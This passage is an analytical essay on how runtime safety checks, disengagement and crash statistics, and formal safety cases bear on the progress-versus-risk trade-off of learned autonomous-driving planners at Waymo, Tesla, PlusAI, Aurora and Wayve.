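In December 2025, Waymo outlined a design in which a runtime check is one of several safeguards. The design has three systems adapted from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver chooses how the car moves, the Simulator generates situations for training and testing, and the Critic evaluates the driving. Waymo first adapts the foundation model into a large "teacher" for each task. The teachers are too big to run on a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour.

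In the foundation model, one component combines camera, lidar and radar data, and another interprets unusual scenes. For example, the second can prompt the car to turn round if a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane. A decoder uses the output of both to predict other road users' movements, map the road, propose paths and produce signals for validating those paths.

The Driver learns by reinforcement learning in the Simulator, with feedback from the Critic. The Critic also searches records of real driving for poor choices. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the Driver on them, and uses the Simulator and the Critic to test whether the problem is fixed.

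In August 2026, Waymo said that the separate validation layer on the car tests every path against physical constraints and traffic laws, and called the layer a "hard backstop". But the layer is itself AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning, so engineers cannot check it just by reading a short list of rules. Waymo needs evidence about what the layer has learned, as it does for the Driver.

### Shared blind spots

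Systems built from the same model may fail in the same situations. Suppose the foundation model is poor at representing cyclists who are partly hidden by vans. The Driver may miss such a cyclist, the Simulator may rarely generate one, and the Critic may not flag the error in the recording. None of Waymo's internal evidence would then reveal the problem.

Waymo recognises part of this problem, warning that without a robust Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". A separately trained Critic helps, especially if it can use later moments in a recording, when the cyclist has come into view. But the Critic still started from the same model as the Driver. Crashes and passenger complaints are valuable because they don't depend on that model.

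The same concern applies to the validation layer. Suppose the Driver misses a cyclist and proposes a dangerous pass in 1 of every 10,000 encounters with vans, and the layer misses 1 cyclist in 1,000. If the errors are independent, a dangerous pass gets through once in 10 million encounters. If the layer misses the cyclist in half of the cases where the Driver does, one gets through every 20,000 encounters, or 500 times as often. Waymo calls the layer independent but has not said in either post whether the layer has its own perception. The foundation model's validation signals suggest that at least some of the layer's information may come from the same source as the Driver's.

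Zoox goes further in separating its collision checker, which uses "its own perception and algorithms", according to CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026). NVIDIA's parallel safety stack also has its own perception and planning. Even so, no sensor on the car can detect a cyclist completely hidden by a van. Separate systems can also share training data or an incomplete specification.

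A mathematical proof does not remove the problem either. NVIDIA's earlier Safety Force Field could veto and correct a planner's controls, and Ng describes it as provably safe. The proof assumes that all road users follow the same rules and that perception and control stay within their design margins, so it does not hold if perception misses a cyclist.

Developers can measure how independent a check is by collecting cases where the planner made a dangerous error and counting how often the check missed it. That figure is much more useful than the check's average error rate.

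### The dispute over pure end-to-end designs

Part of Waymo's case against pure end-to-end systems is that the explicit objects and road layouts in its own model make validation possible while the car drives. Thirumalai told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", and that a car cannot simply refresh after a mistake.

Mobileye's *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving* made an older version of the argument. An end-to-end system might run for a few hours between failures, but safe deployment needs orders of magnitude more, and each tenfold improvement is harder than the last. It cited a Tesla demonstration with roughly one hour between failures. That figure is out of date now that Tesla carries passengers without a safety monitor, but the general point about rare failures still holds.

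In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Wayve's Kendall criticised calls for end-to-end AI "with hard constraints". He said combining rules with learning often gives the worst of both approaches, or just adds cost and complexity. He also thinks it is naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be so interpretable that engineers can trace an outcome to a single line of code.

Tesla's Elluswamy objects that the interfaces between modules are "leaky abstractions" that fail to pass on all the uncertainty in the raw measurements. Runtime checks have the same problem, since a check that works from a list of objects has less information than the network it overrules. A check with one rule against puddles and another against the oncoming lane also cannot determine which rule the car should break in his puddle example. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the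 future of self-driving*, he argued that robots trained on human data learn values aligned with human ones.

That last claim is too strong, because a network that imitates human drivers also copies bad ones and can learn the wrong cues. The objection to simple rules is better, but it applies much less to a check that rejects only paths likely to cause a collision than to one that forbids crossing the centre line. Kendall himself says that Wayve can't just add data and hope that hallucinations disappear, so the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The main question is whether an explicit check makes fewer mistakes than the network, or at least different ones. Waymo's approach seems more cautious, but Waymo doesn't say in its two posts how often the validation layer intervenes or how often it is wrong.

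### How much checks help

DriveSafer, by Sural and Rajkumar, adds safety constraints to the DiffusionDrive planner. During training, it penalises paths that leave the drivable area, come too close to other road users or change acceleration abruptly. While driving, it generates alternatives to the planner's first choice by changing the speed or heading by 5% or shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It scores these alternatives and the planner's top three choices using a map and predicted movements, then picks the safest path.

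On NAVSIM, this cut the number of zero-score scenes by 48%, to 340, or about one scene in 36. NAVSIM leaves out easy scenes, so that is not the failure rate for ordinary driving. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Drivable-area failures fell from 448 to 154, while other zero-score scenes fell only from 205 to 186. This makes sense because a map shows where the road is, but the system has to predict where other people will go. Sural and Rajkumar report only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the choice of path.

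*AutoAgent0* adds one component at a time to an existing planner, SparseDriveV2, without retraining it. On the paper's simulated routes, the car can get stuck in the course of a whole journey, which cannot happen in NAVSIM.

| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule-based check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better scene information | 74.0% | 0.050 |
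| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with perfect scene information | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The check alone prevented most collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because it had no good alternative to a rejected path. Better information about the scene reduced collisions and increased route completion, which supports the concern about shared perception. Adding recovery manoeuvres then got more cars past obstructions but led to more collisions. In a separate comparison, braking whenever the car came closer than the RSS distance reduced the share of successful routes from 63.8% to 55.6%.

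### The check's own trade-off

A check can miss a dangerous path, or raise a false alarm and reject a safe one. Making it stricter usually reduces misses and increases false alarms. Suppose a fleet tries to pass stopped vans a million times, and 100 of the proposed passes are dangerous. The table compares two invented settings for the same check.

| Setting | Dangerous passes rejected | Dangerous passes missed | Safe passes rejected |
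|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 98 | 2 | 20,000 |

The strict setting prevents 18 more dangerous passes but causes 19,000 more needless stops. At 30 seconds each, those stops add about 158 hours of delay. If one dangerous pass in ten would end in a head-on collision and one needless stop in 10,000 causes a rear-end collision, the strict setting prevents 1.8 head-on collisions and adds 1.9 rear-end ones. It might still be better, because head-on collisions are usually worse, but someone has to judge whether that outweighs the added rear-end collisions and delay.

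The threshold therefore sets a trade-off between progress and safety, whatever the planner learned. Developers should test the planner with and without the check, for example by repeating the earlier tests with different gaps and delays. They also need a test for cars that stop and never continue, because a check that tests only for collisions will usually accept standing still and so will not correct a planner that is too cautious.

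### What frequent rejections reveal

A check that often rejects the planner's paths may be preventing crashes, but frequent rejections are also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a new version of the planner proposes ten times as many dangerous passes, and the lenient check still catches 80% of them. The number it misses rises from 20 to 200 per million attempts. In the first 50,000 attempts, the developer would expect only one collision and might well see none. But rejections over the same attempts would rise from about 54 to 90, giving an earlier warning.

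A rejection might result from the planner's trade-off, its perception or the check itself. Even the lenient check in the example is right in only about one rejection in 14. Developers should therefore save the rejected paths and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed them. If the dangerous paths cluster after long waits, the planner may be giving too much weight to delay. If they cluster at dusk, perception is a more likely cause.

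The raw count can also be misleading. In *AutoAgent0*, the same planner triggered the fallback 54.2 times per kilometre when the car could only brake or stop, and 20.3 times when it could use recovery manoeuvres. A car stuck behind one van can trigger a check repeatedly, so developers should count separate encounters as well as individual rejections. A very low count is not conclusive, because a check that shares the planner's blind spots will rarely reject its choices.

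Guan and colleagues recommend that researchers report what triggers a check, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress, comfort and rule violations. They warn that a check can mask a planner's weaknesses. This can also happen during training. If the check replaces every dangerous path before the reward is calculated, the planner may never be penalised for proposing one. Developers can avoid this by penalising the original proposal even when the check replaces it.

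## Reading disengagement and crash data

Outsiders seldom see how often a runtime check rejects the planner's paths, so they usually judge a driving system by its crashes and disengagements (moments when automated control ends during a test drive). Both kinds of data come from real roads and can expose problems that a simulator misses. But neither directly measures how a planner trades progress against safety, and the most widely quoted figures are easy to misread.

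### What California counted as a disengagement

California has been the main public source of disengagement figures because it began requiring companies to report them in 2014. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies also had to report their test mileage, the type of road, the cause, and whether the car or a person had ended automated control.

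This definition excludes a takeover at the end of a driver's shift. It probably also excludes a takeover because the car has sat behind a delivery van for five minutes, unless waiting there was dangerous.

Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in California from December 2024 to November 2025, the latest annual reporting period, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV gave no overall disengagement rate in this announcement and warned that the disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. The reports also exclude simulation, testing in other states and driving under deployment permits. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, nevertheless used them to attack Uber's plan to launch robotaxis with the developer Nuro, whose average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement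 in 2024 to 646 in 2025.

### What the 2026 rules changed

California ended disengagement reporting under new rules that took effect on April 28, 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV says it no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety, since many happen for routine or precautionary reasons. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, which is broader than the definition in the code, so companies may well have also differed on what counted as a disengagement.

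California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists the replacement reports. Every permit holder must report collisions and mileage, and the other reports required depend on the permit. Monthly reporting began in August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by the end of September.

| Permit | Additional reports |
|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Hard braking, system failures |
| Driverless testing | Hard braking, immobilised vehicles |
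| Deployment | Immobilised vehicles, or system failures for level 3 cars |

A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. During testing, a failure counts only if the test driver takes over in response. A hard-braking event occurs when the car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. The manufacturer must also report the type of object that triggered the braking. Since July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when an autonomous vehicle appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV.

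The change has a serious drawback for anyone studying a planner's trade-off. Suppose a fault-free planner pulls out round the van too close to an oncoming car, and the test driver brakes. The old definition clearly covered this takeover, but the new one arguably doesn't, because nothing malfunctioned and the hard-braking rule doesn't apply on a 25 mph street. However, reports of immobilised vehicles should show some excessive caution that the old figures missed, and they cover commercial service as well as testing.

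### Why the disengagement rate misleads

Suppose a company tests one planner for a million miles, and a nervous driver would want to take over in 4,000 situations. Without a takeover, the car would crash or nearly crash in 200 of them. If the company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, it records 4,000 takeovers, or one every 250 miles. If it tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, it records 200, or one every 5,000 miles. The second figure looks twenty times better, even though the planner is the same and the second policy is more dangerous.

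Routes have a similar effect. Nuro's average could have fallen because its planner got worse, because it moved its tests to harder streets, or because its drivers became more cautious, and the average alone does not show which.

Timid driving can also improve the rate. A planner that never passes a stopped van will never need the driver to take over in the oncoming lane. If the driver eventually takes over to get the car moving, the company may not have to report it. Trying to maximise miles per disengagement would therefore reward caution without limit.

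### Replaying takeovers

Disengagements are more useful as a source of individual cases. The developer can load the recorded scene into a simulator, start just before the takeover, and let the planner continue driving. The developer should run each case many times, varying how the other road users respond, as in a scenario test. Waymo's 419 simulated collisions, described earlier, came from replaying takeovers this way.

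The developer then sorts the cases. A choice was too bold if the planner had an accurate picture of the scene and the replay shows more risk than the specification allows. It was too timid if the specification required the car to go and the planner would have kept waiting. Dangerous cases caused by poor perception or another fault go in a separate group.

Here are invented results for two releases of the planner above, each tested for a million miles by drivers who take over whenever they feel uneasy.

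| Result of replay | Release 1 | Release 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Too bold | 120 | 180 |
| Dangerous because of another fault | 80 | 50 |
| Too timid | 600 | 150 |
| Takeover made little difference | 3,200 | 2,620 |
| All takeovers | 4,000 | 3,000 |

The overall rate improves from 250 to 333 miles per takeover, but the planner makes 50% more choices that are too bold. It now favours progress more, which the overall rate doesn't show because timid behaviour has fallen. Drivers who waited until a crash looked likely would have taken over 230 times with the new release, compared with 200 with the old one, so the new release would look worse under their policy.

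A developer comparing two releases should run each one on the takeovers from the other. Running release 2 only on the takeovers from release 1 would save test miles, but the comparison would be unfair to release 1, because those scenes were selected for its poor performance. The developer should also replay a random sample of uninterrupted driving, since a driver who trusts the car too much may not take over when it makes a bold choice.

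### How many miles without a death are enough

Once a company removes the test driver, crashes become the main public evidence. The worst ones are so rare that a clean record can mean very little. Suppose fatal events happen independently at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in N miles is e^(−rN). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

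e^(−rN) = 0.05, so rN = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/N

This is the "rule of three". If there are no events in N miles, the rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate of traffic deaths at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. A fleet would need to drive 240 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers if their rate is 1.25, or about 273 million if it is 1.1. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this argument famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study that used a rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

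A single death raises the bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so the distance required at a rate of 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles rises from 240 million to about 380 million miles. Driving the 30 million miles quoted earlier from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues without a death would rule out only rates above 10 per 100 million miles, eight times the human rate.

### Evidence lost between releases

The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, but developers keep changing the software. Waymo's fleet had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). It passed 220 million by the end of March 2026, adding roughly 50 million miles in three months. If a fleet driving at that pace got a new planner every two months, each version would drive about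 33 million miles. Even with no deaths, this would only show that the version's fatality rate was below about 9 per 100 million miles.

Adding the miles from earlier versions helps if the versions behave alike, but it can hide an increase in risk. If a new release doubles the risk of a fatal crash, and the company combines the release's first 10 million miles with 220 million from earlier releases, the average risk rises by only 4%. The assumption that versions behave alike is harder to defend for an end-to-end planner, because retraining the network on new scenes can change its behaviour in old ones.

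Minor crashes give faster feedback. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, so human drivers would have around 70 in 33 million miles. A developer could detect a large change from that number within one release. But fatal crashes may not change in proportion. A more aggressive planner might have fewer minor rear-end crashes because it brakes less, but more head-on collisions.

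### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has the strongest crash record of any driverless service. Its June 2026 update (Waymo, 2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles in five areas. Compared with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer causing any reported injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. The comparison includes crashes that were someone else's fault, which is sensible for judging a trade-off because a car that brakes needlessly may cause others to hit it from behind.

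Waymo's safety data website compares the crash rate of its cars when driving with no human driver to a human benchmark, on surface streets but not freeways. Its charts show 95% confidence intervals. An older version of the site also gave results for people outside cars, as both percentage reductions and numbers of crashes avoided. From those two figures, a reader can estimate how many such crashes Waymo had and, assuming the human benchmark is exact, how uncertain each reduction is.

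| Injury crashes involving | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 94 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclists | 44 | 8 | 82% | 64% to 92% |

The intervals are wide because Waymo had few of these crashes, but even their lower ends are large reductions. The gains therefore don't seem to come from shifting risk from passengers to pedestrians and cyclists.

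Errors in the human benchmark are a bigger worry than chance. Many crashes are never reported to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. In explaining its own figures, Tesla cites a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes depended on a correction of that size, removing the correction would still leave a large reduction, about 74%.

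David Zipper of MIT, a critic of Waymo's figures, wrote that "we don't yet know" whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human one (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the rarity of catastrophic crashes and to the fact that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped. These last two points limit how far the results extend, but they do not account for a large reduction in injuries on the roads where Waymo does drive.

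Insurance data helps address part of Zipper's objection. A study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, used liability claims instead of police reports. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The age of ordinary cars therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage. The study is not fully independent, because the insurer Swiss Re collaborated on it with Waymo.

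*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage figures. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than the total, its share of all crashes falls. The results fit an earlier study of 56.7 million Waymo miles, which found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. This agreement supports the pattern but not the size of the reduction, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

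The measured safety benefit also depends on which outcome is counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, which found an 80% reduction in injury crashes but only 55% in police-reported crashes. According to its release notes, Waymo (2025) refocused its website on the most severe outcomes in June 2025. Severe outcomes matter most to the public, but milder crashes are more useful for quickly detecting that a new release drives differently.

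### Tesla's claims for supervised driving

Tesla's best-known figures concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Because this is a driver-assistance system, they measure the planner and its supervising driver together.

Tesla executives have claimed that a car using FSD is ten times as safe as one driven by a human. A Reuters investigation, republished by MEXC (2026), found that one mismatch had inflated the claim by a factor of three. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are less severe. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called the company's November 2025 report "marketing puffery". He also noted that the average American car in the comparison is more than 12 years old.

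Tesla replies that the towing data is the closest match among the federal sources it considered, and that the most direct comparison is with its own cars driven manually. The second point is good, and it weakens the headline claim. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives Tesla's figures as one major collision per 660,000 miles for American drivers overall, and one per 2.2 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. By this method, a Tesla is already 3.3 times as safe as the average when a human drives it without FSD.

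Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas. Major collisions were 69% less frequent with FSD on arterial roads, 50% on urban collector roads and 40% on local streets. The dossier covers nearly 2 billion FSD miles in 2025, so chance is a minor concern. The larger problem is that drivers decide when to use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that the results show an association but do not prove that FSD caused the reduction.

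The same dossier reports 793,000 miles of testing in Europe with no collisions due to FSD's performance. By the rule of three, this rules out only collision rates above one per 264,000 miles. That rate is two and a half times Tesla's figure for major collisions among American drivers. The absence of collisions is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially because trained engineers were supervising the cars.

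In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to examine Tesla's claims. In their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), they repeat the objections about airbags and older cars and add two more. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD creates a dangerous situation and the driver takes control ten seconds before the crash, Tesla counts it as a manual crash, which makes FSD look safer and human driving look more dangerous. Tesla also relies on data the car sends, which may not arrive if a severe crash destroys the transmitter.

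The senators asked NHTSA to answer by July 6 whether it had evaluated the claims or requested the underlying data. They also asked it to make companies disclose mileage, fleet size, road type and the method behind any public safety claim. NHTSA collects crash reports without mileage, so it cannot calculate crash rates per mile from them. Kirkham (2026), in *US senators ask for review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data*, reported that NHTSA was reviewing the letter and that Tesla had not responded to a request for comment.

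Tesla's robotaxis have a separate and much shorter record. In late February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that they were crashing about four times as often as humans, by Tesla's own benchmark. One crash happened at 2 mph, although its report was later changed to include a hospitalisation. A fair comparison would need human crashes of similar severity, the same standard that critics apply to Tesla's claims for FSD.

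### What a crash rate reveals about the trade-off

A low crash rate puts an upper bound on the harm a planner's trade-off can be causing, and can show a positive risk balance on the roads where the data was collected. It provides much less information about the trade-off itself, because neither a crash rate nor a single crash distinguishes a planner that accepts too much risk from one that underestimates risk.

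Measuring delay alongside crashes helps explain a fall in crashes. If the cars wait no longer than before, the developer has probably improved perception, prediction or control. If delays grow, the planner may simply have become more cautious. The comparison requires similar routes and traffic before and after the change.

Even together, crash and delay data show only the average trade-off between safety and time. Suppose a fleet passes 10 million vans, saves 40 seconds each time and has one crash. That is nearly 13 years of delay saved per crash, which makes the planner seem very cautious. But almost all the crash risk might come from 10,000 of those passes, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a crash. In those passes, the planner accepts one expected crash for about every four and a half days saved. To find them, the developer has to examine the riskiest passes the planner chose to make,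 including those that ended safely.

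## Building the safety case

A developer may now have a written trade-off, an audited reward, thousands of simulations of the planner passing stopped vans, and a crash record. The safety case has to connect this evidence to the claim that the planner is safe enough to deploy. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) calls evidence without a claim "simply trivia" and a claim without evidence baseless.

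### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the planner waits when the gap in oncoming traffic is under six seconds". The evidence might be simulator results, and the argument is the reasoning that connects those results to the claim. The context specifies the software version, the vehicle and the operational design domain. A defeater is a specific reason the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. For example, if every simulation took place in daylight, the planner might still misjudge gaps at night. The developer can refute this defeater with tests at night, limit the claim to daylight, or openly accept the remaining risk.

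Claims form a tree, with a broad claim about safety at the top and claims narrow enough to test at the bottom. Many developers draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols for goals, strategies and evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer method, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0. It gives defeaters a formal place in the tree and adds side claims, which justify individual steps in the reasoning.

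Their argument tree begins by replacing the claim "the vehicle is acceptably safe" with "the vehicle meets all its requirements", which is easier to test. This step depends on a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. For a learned planner, that side claim is probably the hardest part of the case to support, because the developer trained a network to avoid having to write down everything that matters.

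### What UL 4600 and York's guidance require

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous products. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that the standard sets out the minimum topics for a safety case to address but doesn't prescribe how to structure the argument. For a learned component, the developer has to argue that the training data are adequate, that the network copes with variation in its inputs, and that later changes to the network will not undermine safety. The standard sets no pass mark for any of these, so two developers can follow it and accept quite different levels of risk.

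Researchers at the University of York wrote two guides that describe the argument in more detail. AMLAS covers a single machine-learning component. The developer first turns the safety requirements for the whole system into requirements for the component, then argues that the data suit those requirements, that the training was sound, that the component passes tests on separate data, and that it still works once installed in the vehicle. SACE covers the whole autonomous system, including its operating context, the hazardous scenarios it could meet there, and what it does when it leaves that context.

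For the delivery van, a developer would use SACE to work out when the car must wait, and AMLAS to argue that the network learned to wait in those situations. This division suits a pedestrian detector, which has a narrow task, better than an end-to-end planner, whose requirements are nearly the requirements for driving itself. Chen and colleagues also criticise AMLAS for relying on manual work and for focusing on development, with less attention to systems that keep changing after release.

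### Waymo's method and its twelve criteria

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. Favarò and colleagues' 2023 paper divides the sources of that risk into architectural hazards, such as a sensor blind spot; behavioural hazards, such as driving too close to someone; and operational hazards, such as badly secured cargo. Each of the company's testing methods has an acceptance criterion, and the safety case argues separately that the criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the car meets it. An assessor can therefore accept that a fleet meets its target for collisions and still object that the target is too lenient.

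The paper also records which kinds of behaviour each method covers. For example, it distinguishes a responder, which reacts to another road user's surprising move, from an initiator, which makes one. A Waymo car that pulls out round the van in front of an oncoming car is the initiator. Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing covers only the responder role, so even a perfect result would not show that the planner waits for a safe gap.

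*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) presents the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a release is ready. The criteria are grouped below by what each can reveal about the trade-off between progress and safety.

| What the criteria cover | Criteria | Bearing on the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Impeded Progress | Direct, since it limits improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
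| Behaviour in particular situations | Rules of the Road Compliance; Vulnerable Road Users Interactions; High Severity Assessment | Partial, since reviewers may find individual choices that were too bold |
| Collision outcomes | Collision Avoidance Testing; Predicted Collision Risk | Mainly outcomes compared with a human benchmark |
| Engineering and operations | System Safety; Cybersecurity; Verification and Validation; Conservative Severity Estimates; Risk Management; Field Safety | Indirect, through how well the company finds and fixes problems |

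Waymo's Impeded Progress targets cover stops near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, trips the car cannot finish, and the collisions that improper stops and slow driving may cause. They omit the passenger's lost time, so Waymo treats excess caution mainly as a danger and a nuisance to others. This is sensible in a safety review, but it leaves out part of the trade-off.

A release could also meet both the delay and collision targets but drive too cautiously on quiet streets and too aggressively after a long wait. None of the twelve criteria directly compares the risk the car took with the time it saved, so reviewers would have to notice the pattern in individual events.

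At Waymo, each method's owner reports to a steering committee, which advises a Safety Board that makes the final decision. No criterion formally outranks another, although a single event has blocked a deployment in the past. The board would have to decide, for example, whether to accept a release that caused slightly fewer collisions but blocked traffic twice as often. It can also limit a release to fewer miles, fewer places or milder weather. Waymo did not publish its targets with the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how much traffic delay the board would accept for a given reduction in risk.

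Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that the company uses crash data after deployment to check whether its predictions were correct. This is a useful check on the collision criteria but, for the reasons given in the previous section, a weak one on the trade-off.

### PlusAI and Aurora

PlusAI and Aurora develop driverless trucks, and both have published the upper levels of their safety cases. PlusAI builds its system on end-to-end models. Its top claim is that the system "is engineered, tested, and validated to meet best practice standards for public road deployment". This is weaker than claiming that the truck is safe, since best practice for a new technology may not be good enough.

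The PlusAI framework includes claims about the accuracy of the system's perception and motion forecasts, the coverage of its training data, and a rule-based safety check called Guardrails. PlusAI has published no claim about how the truck should trade progress against safety. The company concedes that nobody can mathematically prove its learned driving component, Reflex, will always make the right decision. It relies on Guardrails to reject unsafe paths, and on a controlled stop if no valid path remains. The safety case therefore depends heavily on evidence about Guardrails, including how often it stops the truck needlessly.

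PlusAI treats needless braking as a hazard. Lathi and Dingli (2026), in *PlusAI Safety Analysis Framework (SAF)*, describe a truck that brakes hard on a motorway for an empty plastic bag while a car follows close behind. They break the event into a flaw (the perception system cannot distinguish light debris from a solid obstacle), a trigger (the bag) and a situation (high speed with a close follower). This breakdown turns "prevent unintended braking" into a testable requirement that the perception module must distinguish harmless debris from physical obstacles.

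The method is good, but the result depends on finding the right flaw. If the truck had recognised the bag and braked anyway, because its training penalised contact with any object, better perception would not stop it from braking. An engineer would first need to check whether the truck still braked when given a correct description of the bag.

The top claim in Aurora's safety case is that its vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five claims support it: the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The trade-off would fall mostly under proficiency, which covers normal driving and unusual cases. Aurora asks for both product evidence, such as test results, and process evidence that its staff produced those results rigorously. It also tailors the case to each vehicle, setting and mode of operation, so it drops claims about a test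 driver when the vehicle operates without one.

Both companies measure progress towards a finished case. Aurora promised not to launch driverless operations until its case was closed, and reported 97% completion on its readiness measure at the end of October 2024. PlusAI aimed for 100% on its own measure by launch, according to EVMagz. These figures help managers but don't show which claims remain open, and the last 3% may include the hardest ones.

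PlusAI also reports the share of trips completed without remote assistance or a safety driver's intervention, which was 76% in mid-2025. This measure can be misleading as evidence of readiness, because a truck that takes a risky gap without a crash scores better than one that stops and requests remote assistance.

### Two cases for learned planners

Two research papers come closer to addressing a learned trade-off. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action planner that drives in the CARLA simulator and can follow spoken-style instructions such as "overtake" or "reverse". The paper provides two reusable argument templates, one to support the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions and the other to support the claim that it accepts safe ones.

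To fill in the templates, they list nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing, and work out what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. Standard hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so they add "safe events", in which following the instruction is the correct outcome. Safe events are useful for any argument about a trade-off, because a planner that rejects every instruction would satisfy the first template but fail the second.

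Yu and colleagues' reason for accepting safe instructions is less convincing. They say the system has to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points, which makes sense on a simulator leaderboard but does not show how much delay people would accept. The case also labels each instruction as safe or dangerous, with no category for one whose risk is worth taking to avoid a long delay. Its evidence comes from the hazard analysis and SimLingo's documentation, and its context is limited to CARLA. They leave ambiguous or hostile instructions, conflicting sensor information, uncertainty and ethical decisions for future work.

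Chen and colleagues, including a safety engineer from Wayve, apply Assurance 2.0 to Wayve's end-to-end driving system. They divide the work into requirements, testing and post-deployment, then into 15 stages. For each stage, they argue that the people, tools, methods, materials and organisational environment are suitable, and that each has been properly measured. That gives ten subcases per stage, or at least 150 in total.

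The paper works through three groups of subcases. To show that the requirements are sound, it cites requirement documents, reviews and a score for the training dataset. To show that the testers are competent, it cites their CVs and checks of their qualifications. For monitoring after deployment, it lists documented methods and audit reports. All of this is reasonable evidence about how the company works, but none of it measures how the planner drives, so a company with excellent staff and good records could still train a planner that pulls out too early.

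The decomposition also includes component development in the requirements phase instead of giving it a separate branch. Training deserves its own branch because an end-to-end planner acquires its trade-off there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence and propose adding quantitative ones.

### A worked argument for the trade-off

None of the cases above contains a developed argument about how the planner itself trades off progress against risk. Such an argument could start with the claim that, in its operating domain, the planner gives up progress whenever proceeding would create unreasonable risk. A car that never moves would satisfy this claim, so the case also needs a second claim that the planner proceeds when the risk is reasonable.

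The example below covers only the van, and its figures are invented. A full case would need similar evidence for junctions, merges, crossings and other situations in the domain.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The specification forbids every pass with an unreasonable risk | A justified risk limit, with simulations of the passes it allows | Some permitted passes exceed the limit |
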